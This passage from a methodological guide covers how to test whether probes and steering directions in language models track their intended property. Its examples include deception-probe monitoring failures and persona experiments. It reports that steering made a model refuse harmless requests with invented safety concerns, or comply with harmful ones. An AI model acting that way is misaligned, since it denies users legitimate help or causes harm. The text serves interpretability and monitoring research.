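A person still needs to check automatic matches in context. Taylor and colleagues used LexOPS to find replacements for "butterfly" in a sentence about an enormous butterfly, and it returned "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" and "machinery". All four met the numerical criteria, but Taylor and colleagues judged "satellite" the most plausible in the sentence.

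### Checking the balance

After matching, the researcher should compare the classes on every feature, including those not used for matching. CRAN's *Using the R package anticlust for stimulus selection in experiments* describes two sets of items meant to differ only in frequency. Their mean frequencies are 16.25 and 21.12, while their mean consistency ratings are 4.39 and 4.38, and both sets average 3.50 syllables. Standard deviations matter as well as means, because a class of medium-length prompts can have the same average length as a mix of very short and very long ones.

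Kiss and colleagues count groups as matched when the p-value for a difference exceeds a threshold such as 0.2 or 0.5. This is stricter than the usual 0.05, but p-values also depend on sample size. If two classes differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a t-test gives p ≈ 0.35 with 20 prompts per class and p ≈ 0.003 with 200. Discarding prompts can therefore make a difference insignificant without making it smaller. Better measures of balance are the size of the difference, in standard deviations, and the score of a text-only baseline retrained on the selected prompts.

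### Regression to the mean

Even a perfect balance table can mislead if the features contain measurement error. Suppose a language model rates the formality of prompts from 0 to 10. Benchmark questions average 7, user messages average 3, and the researcher keeps only prompts rated 5 from each class. A benchmark question rated 5 is unusually informal for its class, probably in part because an error lowered its rating. A user message rated 5 is unusually formal for its class, so its rating probably has an error in the other direction.

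If a fraction r of the variance in ratings within each class reflects real differences, and both the real values and the errors are normally distributed, the expected real formality of a prompt is

class mean + r × (rating − class mean).

With r = 0.6, this is 7 + 0.6 × (5 − 7) = 5.8 for the benchmark questions and 3 + 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 4.2 for the user messages. In this invented example, the ratings match exactly, but a real difference of 1.6 points remains, and a probe that responds to formality could use it to tell the two sets apart.

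This is regression to the mean, the tendency of items selected for extreme measurements to be less extreme when measured again. Length in characters avoids the problem because it has no measurement error. For ratings, the researcher can select prompts using one set of ratings and check the balance with an independent set. Averaging the ratings of several raters also helps, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

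### Choosing prompts on which explanations disagree

A researcher with two explicit explanations can search the pool for the prompts that best separate them. Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the scores they predict for prompt x, and let σ(x) be the standard deviation of actual scores around either prediction. If the errors are normal and the first explanation is right, the log of the likelihood ratio in its favour averages

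(f₁(x) − f₂(x))² / 2σ(x)².

For independent prompts, these averages add up, so the most informative prompts are those with the largest |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| / σ(x). Because the gap |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| is squared, one prompt with a gap of 4 is as informative as four prompts with a gap of 2 and the same noise.

The idea comes from the statistics of experimental design. Box and Hill published a method for choosing experiments to discriminate between mechanistic models in 1967, and Atkinson and Fedorov analysed the case of two rival models in 1975. Atkinson and Fedorov assume that one model is true and maximise the gap that remains after adjusting the other to fit as closely as possible. The worked example below shows that such adjustments matter for probes too.

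### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, used predicted disagreement to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Networks that recognise handwritten digits well give nearly the same answers on ordinary digits, so these can't show which network sees most like a person. The team therefore generated images that one network would classify as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. For networks A and B, they scored each image by

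c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is the probability A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, and B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.1 to 7, then c is 0.8. If both networks see only a 7, c is close to 0. Starting from random noise, an optimiser changed the pixels to increase c.

The first experiment compared nine networks on 100 ordinary digits and 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of networks. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. The best predictor of their ratings was a generative network, which models what each digit looks like instead of only learning to tell digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, however, it did worse than the conventional networks.

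A second experiment, with seven networks and small pictures of objects such as cats and horses, had a similar result. A partly generative network was best overall, but a conventional one was best on ordinary photographs. Which network looks best therefore depends on the mix of items, and a study that reports only selected items can mislead readers about performance on typical ones.

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, compared this kind of selection with more common methods. They trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks, then tested how well each predicted people's judgments of how different two faces look. One set of 144 computer-generated faces was random, another systematically covered a range of differences, and a third was optimised to separate the networks. Thirty people judged each set.

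No single network was best on either the random or the systematic set. On the systematic set, people agreed closely with each other and all six networks predicted their judgments well, so any one of them tested alone would have looked successful. On the optimised set, and again on a second optimised set, a network trained to recover the settings that generated a face did significantly better than the other five. However, this network had an advantage because the same software generated its training images and the test faces.

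The study has two features worth copying. First, the team trained several copies of each network from different random starting weights, and optimised the faces so that one copy would predict another better than any different network did. This prevented them from mistaking random variation between copies for a difference between training tasks. Second, they simulated responses from each network to check that their analysis would identify the network that had produced them.

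Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, selected items from an existing pool, which is closer to what a prompt researcher would do. They asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models assigned to the sentences. On 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit, any two models agreed 84.5% of the time on average, and the models did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted the human answers.

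The team then ranked 231,725 Reddit sentences by probability under each model, which removed differences in scale. They kept the 85,749 sentences that fell below the median for at least one model and above it for another. From these they chose ten pairs for each of the 36 combinations of two models. In each pair, one sentence was as improbable as possible for the first model but above the median for the second, and the other was the reverse.

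For example, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, scored the sentence about rust higher, and all ten people who saw the pair preferred it. Across the selected pairs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted human choices best, and a model based on counts of two-word sequences did worst.

People also agreed less often on the selected pairs. At least nine out of ten gave the same answer for only 36.6% of them, compared with 52.2% of random pairs. Prompts that separate competing explanations may likewise be ambiguous and have noisy scores, so the selection rule should divide by σ(x).

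### From human judgments to directions

All three studies compare models of human judgment. The models compute predictions, and people's responses show which model predicts best. In a study of a direction, the scores w·h take the place of people's responses, and claims such as "this direction tracks tests" or "this direction tracks layout" take the place of the models. These claims don't come with numerical predictions, so the researcher has to turn each claim into numbers.

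People, or a language model other than the one under study, can rate each prompt in the pool for the target property and for the confound. The researcher then fits each rating to the probe's scores on a separate set of agreement prompts, which gives f₁ and f₂ in the same units. Ranks also give a common scale, but they discard how far apart the prompts are.

Noise also means something different here, because people disagree with each other, while a probe gives the same prompt essentially the same score every time. The relevant noise is the variation between prompts that should score alike, such as several wordings of one request. The researcher can estimate it from prompts that won't appear in the final test.

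A pair of networks generates exact predictions, but ratings contain errors, so the prompts with the largest predicted gaps will tend to be those whose errors happened to widen the gap. This is regression to the mean again, and a second set of ratings for the selected prompts will give a more realistic estimate of how far the explanations disagree.

### A worked example

Suppose a direction might track tests or multiple-choice layout, and the pool contains five prompts. All the numbers below are invented.

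| Prompt | Tests, f₁ | Layout, f₂ | Noise, σ | Gap | Gap / σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question with four options | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Request for a film recommendation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exam question in free prose | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Driving-test question in free prose | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| User choosing between four lettered phones | 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 7 | 2 |

The phone request has the largest gap, but it is noisy enough to rank third after we divide by σ. If the researcher can use only two prompts, the rule selects the exam and driving-test questions in free prose. If the direction tracks tests, the expected log likelihood ratio for the two together is 3²/2 + 2.5²/2 ≈ 7.6, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2,000.

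This assumes the researcher knows the zero point of the score. Otherwise, a defender of the layout explanation can add 5.5 to all its predictions. It then predicts 7.5 for both questions, only half a point from what the tests explanation predicts. The average log ratio falls to about 0.06, which makes the two prompts almost useless for telling the explanations apart.

Replacing the driving-test question with the phone request solves this. The tests explanation predicts a higher score for the exam question, while the layout explanation predicts a higher score for the phone request, and adding the same constant to both scores can't change which is higher. The average log ratio is 6.5 if the zero point is known and about 5.2 if it is unknown, and 5.2 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 180. Researchers should therefore select prompts on both sides of the disagreement, as the sentence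 study did within every pair. Including the two agreement prompts would also help determine the zero point and the scale.

### Choosing prompts by their scores

Selection must not depend on the result that the study will report. In *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) used 1,081 spoken words that people had tried to identify in background noise to show what can go wrong. For a property such as word frequency, they looked for one set of 50 words that were low on it and another 50 that were high. When they tested later properties, they also matched the two sets on the earlier ones to within 0.05 standard deviations.

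The researchers already knew how often people had recognised each word. For each of three properties, they found one pair of word sets in which the property seemed to help recognition and another in which it seemed to hinder recognition. Both pairs met the same matching criteria, so a balance check would not have revealed the problem.

The same circular selection can produce a false result in a probing study. Suppose a direction doesn't respond to a confound, and 1,000 confound-only prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 50 highest-scoring prompts will average about 2.1. A researcher who presents these 50 as the control set will seem to have found a strong effect of the confound. Running the model again won't expose the mistake, because the prompts will get the same scores.

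Researchers can also bias the selection less deliberately, by drawing several matched samples and reporting the one with the clearest result, or by removing prompts as "unsuitable" only after seeing their scores. The safest approach is to choose prompts based on their text and ratings, then save the list before computing any scores. With a fixed random seed, LexOPS generates the same list every time, so others can reproduce the selection. If the selection has to use probe scores, for instance to find what activates a direction most, the researcher should use one part of the pool to form a hypothesis and another to test it.

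Selecting prompts by the model's behaviour carries a related risk. The harmful requests that a model accepted in Zhao and colleagues' study were useful diagnostic prompts, but a model is more likely to accept a request that seems only mildly harmful. If accepted requests get lower harmfulness scores, this could be because the requests are milder or because the direction tracks refusal. Independent ratings of harm would help separate these explanations.

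Selection isn't always the best use of a pool. When Liben-Nowell and colleagues chose matched sets at random, the sets often failed to show effects present in all 1,081 words, and regression detected effects more reliably. If both the target and the confound vary by degree, a researcher can keep the whole range of prompts and fit

score = a + b × target + c × confound.

The direction stays fixed and the regression only describes its scores, so the regression doesn't remove anything from the activations. The estimates of b and c will still be imprecise if the two ratings are highly correlated. In that case, the most useful prompts to add are those on which the ratings differ.

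### Odd prompts

Searching for maximum disagreement tends to find strange items. Many of the controversial digits looked like meaningless patterns to people, even though two networks gave them different digit labels with high confidence. When Golan and colleagues used an optimiser to rewrite sentences, the results included "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope."

Strange items are fair tests of a complete model of human vision, because such a model should also predict that people will see no digit in a meaningless pattern. Unusual images also reveal differences between models that familiar ones don't. An explanation of a direction usually has a narrower scope. Someone who says that a direction tracks tests probably has no view about a prompt with four lettered options followed by gibberish. A high score on that prompt counts against the explanation only if its defender had predicted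 a low one.

Natural prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it, since the extremes of a large pool contain broken text, mixed languages and conversations cut off halfway. Before looking at any scores, the researcher can read the selected prompts and exclude any where raters can't tell whether the target property is present.

Spreading the selection over ordinary and unusual prompts also helps. Golan and colleagues noticed that improbable starting sentences produced the most disagreement after rewriting. To avoid selecting only those, they required one starting sentence from each tenth of the probability range for every model in a pair. Researchers selecting prompts could do the same with length or likelihood, and include a random sample from the pool to show how the direction behaves on typical prompts.

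## Interpreting strong activations on control prompts

Once the scores are in, a researcher should look at the agreement prompts first, because the diagnostic scores can't be interpreted without them.

### Four outcomes on agreement prompts

| Every explanation predicts | Observed score | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probe works on this kind of prompt | Go on to the diagnostic prompts |
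| High | Low | The readout fails here, or every explanation is wrong | Check the token, layer and context before interpreting anything else |
| Low | Low | Nothing else in these prompts raises the score much | Go on to the diagnostic prompts |
| Low | High | An unlisted confound or a shifted baseline | Score both kinds of agreement prompt in the same context |

A high score on agreement prompts, where every explanation predicts a high score, shows only that the probe works on that kind of prompt. A probe that works on single questions may fail at the end of a long conversation, so a study that places its diagnostic prompts in long conversations needs agreement prompts there too.

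A low score on a prompt where every explanation predicts a high one is more serious, because the readout may be giving low scores to everything. A low score on a confound-only prompt is informative only if the same readout can produce a high score in the same context.

Low scores are less reassuring when every explanation predicts them. Epidemiologists face the same problem with negative controls. They might check whether bias explains a drug's apparent effect by repeating the analysis with an outcome that the drug can't affect but the suspected bias would. An association with that outcome points to bias. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, give three reasons why finding no association doesn't show that bias is absent: there may be too little data, two biases may cancel out, or the control may not share the bias.

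Prompts that should score low need to match those that should score high in length, source and tone, so that they differ only in the features being tested. For example, testing a probe on a ten-word request for a film recommendation can't show whether it responds to long prompts. Researchers seldom explain this reasoning. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 epidemiological papers, of which 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias.

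### High scores on innocent text

*Negative controls* notes that an association in a negative control may come from something other than the suspected confounding, such as measurement error. Similarly, an unexpectedly high score on an agreement prompt shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the list of explanations is incomplete or the scores have shifted.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a deception probe for Gemma 2 9B activated strongly on control prompts, flagging many harmless passages of fiction. The probe's training examples present the same factual statements as answers from the model, after an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. The probe therefore learns to tell which instruction came before the statement.

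In another case, the model had instructions to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A truthful answer should score low whether the probe tracks intent to deceive or false statements.

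The spokesperson instruction may raise the score of every answer that follows it, true or false. To check, a researcher can score lies and truthful answers under the same instruction. If both rise by the same amount, the baseline has shifted but the gap between them has not changed.

A uniform shift can't fully explain these scores. On the dataset Natarajan and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so lies tended to score lower than honest answers. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't change that ranking. They suggest that the probe may respond when an answer departs from what the role calls for, which would raise the scores of honest spokespeople and lower those of lying ones. Departure from the role would then be an unlisted confound. A probe trained with instructions about outright lying scored the Boeing answer correctly.

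### Shifted baselines

Suppose a context, such as a persona prompt or a long conversation, adds the same vector c to every activation. Each score becomes

w·(h + c) = w·h + w·c,

so all the scores move by the constant w·c. A threshold set without that context then gives wrong answers. If a study compares prompts that have the context with prompts that lack it, the shift looks like a response to the target property.

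Natarajan and colleagues subtract each probe's median score on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, to give every probe a comparable zero. This doesn't correct for a shift that affects only some contexts, because it subtracts the same constant from a probe's scores in every context. To correct for such a shift, the researcher needs agreement prompts in each context.

A context can also reverse a direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a "factuality" probe on yes/no questions that Gemma 3 27B saw with nothing before them. They scored both possible answers to each question and added up the differences:

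margin = Σ (score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer).

A shift that affects the true and false answers equally cancels out of the margin between them. After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed, the margin for held-out science questions became negative. The probe had apparently tracked the answer that the context called for, which is usually the true one.

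They then retrained the probe with opposite-day versions of the questions included, and replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. Scores for general questions stayed roughly stable, but scores for questions about the topic, such as whether the model has qualia (subjective experiences), reversed. The general questions served as agreement prompts. Because their scores kept their order, a reversal of the whole readout can't explain the reversal on the other questions.

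### A scale from the agreement prompts

Agreement prompts from the same context give a scale that corrects for a shifted baseline:

position = (score − low mean) / (high mean − low mean).

The low mean is the average score of prompts for which every explanation predicts a low score, and the high mean is the average score of prompts for which every explanation predicts a high one. A position of 0 means a prompt's score matches the low mean, and a position of 1 means it matches the high mean.

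In the earlier example with the mixed direction u + v, target-only prompts have a position of 0.8 and confound-only prompts 0.2. Suppose a new context halves the differences between scores and adds 3 to every score.

| Prompt contains | Original score | Score in new context | Position in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Target only | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Confound only | 1 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
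| Neither | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The positions don't change. If the researcher had kept the original scale, the confound-only prompts would have seemed to move from 0.2 to 0.7, making the confound look much more important than it is.

This scale simplifies the earlier check for whether the two features' effects are additive. If they are, the positions of target-only and confound-only prompts should sum to 1. Positions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, for example when a prompt has more of the property than any agreement prompt.

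Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. On this scale, a researcher might count confound-only prompts as unresponsive if their average position is below 0.1 and the uncertainty is small enough to exclude, say, 0.2.

### What an intermediate position means

An average position of 0.2 on confound-only prompts has several possible causes. For example, the direction may be a mixture that responds a little to the confound in every prompt, in which case ten prompts would all score near 0.2.

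Ten control prompts can average 0.2 because they all score about 0.2, or because eight score 0 and two score 1. If the probe is meant to detect tests, for instance, those two prompts may quote a real exam, or the researcher may have mislabelled them. Plotting the individual scores usually shows whether the activation is spread across the prompts or confined to a few.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with directions computed from instructions to take or avoid risks. On average, these directions had a large effect on the models' answers to a questionnaire about risk, but the average doesn't describe either of the two kinds of direction well. Directions from statements of intention had a clear effect in all four models. Directions from commands had a clear effect in only five of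 eight tests, and in one model a command direction moved the answers the wrong way.

The third possibility is noise. Suppose the anchors are 5 apart, as in the example, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. The average of ten prompts then has a standard error of 2/√10 ≈ 0.63, or 0.13 on the position scale. A position of 0.2 is only about 1.6 standard errors from 0, so a direction that does not respond to the confound could easily produce it. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be 0.04, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same position.

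Positions become unreliable when the high and low means are close together, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. Kocielnik and colleagues had this problem with a different ratio, the share of a steering effect that remained after they removed part of a direction. Where the original effect was tiny, some shares were −3.88, −8.85 and −12.54. For one family of directions, the plain average was −0.74, while an average that gave more weight to more precise estimates was +0.38. Researchers should therefore report the two anchor means with any position, and should not compute a position if the gap between the means is within the noise.

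### Preferences under an evil persona

Researchers can also change the context deliberately, to separate two explanations. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, wanted to know whether a model represents how much it favours a task, or only what kind of task it is. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had them choose which one to complete. From the choices they estimated a utility μ for every task, such that

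P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A utility gap of 1 means that the model chooses the better task 84% of the time.

They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from activations at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. These correlations can't show that the probe tracks preference. The default assistant tends to prefer harmless tasks to harmful ones, so a probe that detected harmful content could predict much of that pattern. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, argues that if a prompt changes what the model prefers, a probe that tracks descriptions of tasks should stop predicting its preferences, while one that tracks the tasks' value should follow the change.

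Gilg and colleagues trained a second linear probe on the output of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to predict the same utilities. This is a strong text-only baseline because the encoder captures meaning as well as vocabulary.

The main test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless rewrite on the same topic. The researchers supplied an answer that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of the answer. They did this with no persona prompt and again with a prompt describing Damien Kross, a persona who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. The table shows Gemma's average score for harmful tasks minus its average for harmless ones.

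| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the default assistant, the tasks are agreement prompts, because harmless tasks should score higher whether a probe tracks preference or content. They did score higher with both probes. Under the evil persona, the tasks become diagnostic, because the content stays the same while the preference should reverse. The difference in scores reversed with the activation probe but not with the baseline, although the encoder's input also included the persona prompt. A shift that affected all the scores equally can't explain the reversal, because it would cancel in the subtraction.

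The probes differ less than their signs suggest. Only the activation probe's gap changed sign, but the baseline's gap still shrank by 69%. On a scale where 0 is a probe's default gap and 1 is a gap of the same size with the opposite sign, the activation probe moved to 0.63 and the baseline to 0.34. The text of the conversation may therefore account for a good part of the movement. But we shouldn't expect a preference probe to reach 1, since the evil persona may not like harmful tasks as much as the default assistant dislikes them.

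### The Aura control

Any persona prompt might weaken the contrast between harmful and harmless tasks. To check this, Gilg and colleagues ran the same test with "Aura", an AI character that claims to have subjective experience and prefers reflection to routine work. The prompt doesn't mention harm, and harmful requests are among Aura's least preferred tasks. With this prompt, the gap narrowed in both models but never reversed. Some of the shift under the evil persona therefore probably comes from simply having a persona prompt, but the reversal needs a more specific explanation.

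A probe that scores harmful requests higher under the evil persona, Damien Kross, could be tracking his preferences or the vocabulary of his prompt. The prompt mentions threats, sabotage and manipulation, so harmful requests fit the surrounding text better than they would after Aura's prompt. A closer control would be a detective whose prompt lists the same acts and says they disgust him. If the probe tracks preference, it should still score harmless tasks higher than harmful ones under the detective prompt.

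The reversal also occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied answer. At the end of the user's message, where the researchers had trained the probe, the gap shrank in both models but did not change sign. The same happened in Qwen at the end of the answer.

The baseline may itself be partly evaluative, because it learned from the same utilities. In a separate test with true and false statements, a prompt ordering the model to lie reversed the baseline's ranking. Gilg and colleagues argue that this makes it a strong baseline, since its ranking can reverse but didn't under the evil persona. It may also have failed to reverse there because the encoder, which has 8 billion parameters to Gemma's 27 billion, represents the evil persona less fully.

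Results on ordinary tasks weakly support the same conclusion. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, so a probe that repeated the default preferences would have had about that correlation with the persona's utilities. The probe's correlation was +0.24, so it partly tracks the persona, but it explains only 6% of the variation in the persona's utilities. An earlier version of the probe, which read a different token, had a correlation of −0.16 with the utilities of a Damien Kross persona, so the result may also depend on the details of the readout.

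### Preference or compliance

The evil persona prompt describes someone who wants to cause harm, so a harmful answer also complies with the prompt. The vector might therefore track how well a task or answer fits the persona's instructions, rather than preference. Both explanations predict the same reversal, so the prompts that separated preference from content can't separate preference from compliance, and other evidence is needed.

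Gilg and colleagues reply mainly with steering experiments on Gemma. While the model chose between two tasks, they added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Averaged over six personas, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.05 when they subtracted the vector from its tokens to about 0.95 when they added it. They could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. If the vector only increased compliance with the persona, adding it should have pushed the model towards the harmful task, whichever task's tokens they added it to.

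This is good evidence against a general push towards obedience. A narrower compliance explanation is still possible, in which the vector marks a particular task as the one that fits the instructions. Adding the vector to a harmless task would then make that task seem to be the one that fits. The paper says its evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instruction following or on how salient a task is.

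Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message hardly weakened the steering. The probability still ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt and the tasks were in the same message. But a model can also comply with an earlier message, so this result is little evidence for or against the local version.

Prompts with conflicting preferences are more useful. One tells the model that it loves maths and hates cheese, and the task is a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't say which preference should take priority, yet changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. For the compliance explanation to hold, the vector would have to measure how well a task fits the instructions on balance, which is already close to a preference.

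The vector also affects Gemma when there is no persona prompt to comply with. Adding it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Compliance with the user doesn't explain the whole pattern either, because adding the vector sometimes made the model turn down work as beneath it. The researchers also note that they trained the probe without persona prompts, so training didn't reward it for detecting compliance with them. They concede that this is only an argument, since what the probe learned to detect could still be correlated with that compliance.

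Fine-tuning can test a probe on personas that are in the model's weights instead of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model predicted the preferences of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than the original model's preferences did. This suggests that the probe tracks preference rather than compliance with a persona prompt, although the researchers chose the best layer separately for each character, which inflates the probe's results.

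A version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist gave a different result. Harmful requests were among its favourites, and maths ranked lowest. A new probe trained on the sadist predicted its preferences with a correlation of 0.71, but the correlation for the probe from the default assistant was only −0.10. That correlation should have been positive if the default probe tracked preference, and clearly negative if it tracked content, because the sadist's preferences were largely the reverse of the default assistant's.

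A value near zero fits neither explanation and may mean that the readout no longer works in the retrained model. Agreement prompts could test this by comparing tasks that both the default assistant and the sadist like with tasks that both dislike. If the old probe can't separate the two groups, its scores on tasks where the assistant and the sadist disagree can't be interpreted.

Part of the dispute comes from how the study defines preference. If a prompt orders a model to pick cheese tasks and the model does so, its choices count as a preference for cheese. Compliance can be distinguished from preference only when the model's choices depart from its instructions. The most informative cases would be those in which a persona, without steering, chose a task its prompt says it dislikes.

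### Quantity controls for risk-taking directions

Control prompts can also provide directions for steering. Kocielnik and colleagues used them this way in a study of four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, a player decides how many cards to turn over, each of which can bring a gain or a loss. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player earns more by pumping up a balloon that may burst.

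The researchers derived one of the study's directions from commands about risk. For the card game, they subtracted activations for a command to be very cautious and flip few cards from activations for a command to take maximum risks and flip as many as possible. Steering with this direction changed how many cards the models chose, as a risk-taking direction should. But in both games a riskier choice is always a larger number, so the direction could represent larger numbers instead of risk.

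The researchers therefore built a control from the instructions "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", and a similar one for balloon pumps. These instructions don't mention risk, gains or losses. For each direction, the table shows the difference between adding and subtracting it in the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum number of cards or pumps.

| Direction | Card game | Balloon game |
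|---|---|---|
| Command about risk | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| Instruction about quantity | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The quantity directions had the larger effect in both games. Another control contrasted turning over 12 cards with opening 12 boxes, which changes the vocabulary but not the number. Its effect was no larger than that of random directions, the study's baseline for all effects. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) similarly compares probe results with the spread of results from random controls.

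A strong effect from the quantity direction shows that an instruction about quantity is enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that the risk command works the same way, because two different causes can have the same effect. The study tested this by comparing the directions themselves.

In the four models, the cosine similarity between the risk command and the "many cards" direction ranged from 0.24 to 0.45. In every model, this was higher than the risk command's similarity to a second risk direction, built from statements such as an intention to follow a "gain-seeking strategy". On average, then, prompts about many cards and prompts about few cards differ along the supposed risk direction, although neither mentions risk.

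The researchers also removed from each risk direction whatever it shared with 12 control directions, which covered quantities, numerals, task vocabulary and questionnaire formats, and then steered with what was left. The directions built from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%). Removing just the two quantity directions left 43% of the effect, while removing the one for rating format left 100%. The loss therefore came mostly from removing quantity, not from removing directions in general.

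The 32% figure depends on how the researchers averaged over models and directions, and another method gave 14%. Either way, the remaining effect was within the range of effects from random directions at every steering strength they tried.

These results greatly weaken the claim that the command direction makes models more willing to take risks, because its effect in the games is mostly what a direction for choosing large numbers would produce. The direction may still contain something about risk. Turning over many cards is how a player takes a risk in this game, so removing quantity may also remove part of what the command means, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. The directions from task instructions also kept about two-thirds of their effect on questionnaires about personality and risk.

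The researchers also computed directions from the models' own choices, by contrasting situations where a model tended to choose many cards or pumps with situations where it tended to choose few. These directions did better, keeping 74% of their effect after the removal. But a direction from one game had only 7% of its usual effect in the other, so these directions don't represent a general willingness to take risks either.

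A small change to the card game would separate risk from quantity more directly. The model could answer with the number of cards to leave face down, so a riskier choice would be a smaller number. Adding a risk-taking direction should then lower the model's answer, and adding a direction for large numbers should raise it.

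## Separating truth from likelihood, compliance and persona belief

Researchers train truth probes on true and false statements, and lie probes on a model's honest and dishonest answers. Either kind might detect when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. But these probes can also track how likely a text is, whether an answer follows instructions, or what a character in the prompt believes. Researchers have needed several years and most of the methods described so far to separate these explanations.

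### Likely text and negated statements

Language models learn by predicting text, and true statements are often more predictable than false ones. A probe trained to detect truth might therefore track likelihood instead. Marks and Tegmark tested this in two ways.

First, they trained a probe on the "likely" dataset, the text mentioned earlier that contains no factual claims. It has 10,000 passages generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Testing this probe on factual statements shows how a probe that detects only likelihood would behave on them.

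They also added "not" to their factual statements and measured how well truth correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave each statement.

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
| The same with "not" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 |
| The same with "not" | −0.89 |

The sign changes because "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Truth and likelihood predict similar rankings for the affirmative statements but nearly opposite rankings for the negated ones, so the negated statements can show which of the two a probe tracks.

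The probe trained on the "likely" dataset did well on affirmative Spanish translations but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities generalised better than those trained on affirmative ones alone, mainly because they did better on negated translations.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France. Close association accompanies truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction if they contained "not" and in the opposite direction if they didn't. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned. This is consistent with the model representing association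 in early layers and something closer to truth in later ones.

A probe can fail on negated statements even when the model has a general representation of truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. One direction in this space depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn a mixture of the two directions that fails on negated ones.

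### Properties that coincide with truth

Other confounds are harder to remove than negation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to label their statements, which excludes claims about free will or the future economy. Among the facts that remain, nearly every true statement is also easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists, so these facts serve only as agreement prompts.

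Their earlier work shows how badly a probe can fail when such a coincidence no longer holds. Azaria and Mitchell's probes scored over 80% on common facts, but the statements contained no negations. On negated statements, accuracy fell to 40–60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation a belief. It should be accurate and logically coherent, work the same way across subjects, and influence what the model does. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers, for example by checking whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. But a representation of most Westerners' opinions could also pass this test.

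Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a similar point about contrast-consistent search, a method that trains probes without labels. It takes two versions of each question, x⁺ answered "Yes" and x⁻ answered "No", and minimises the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

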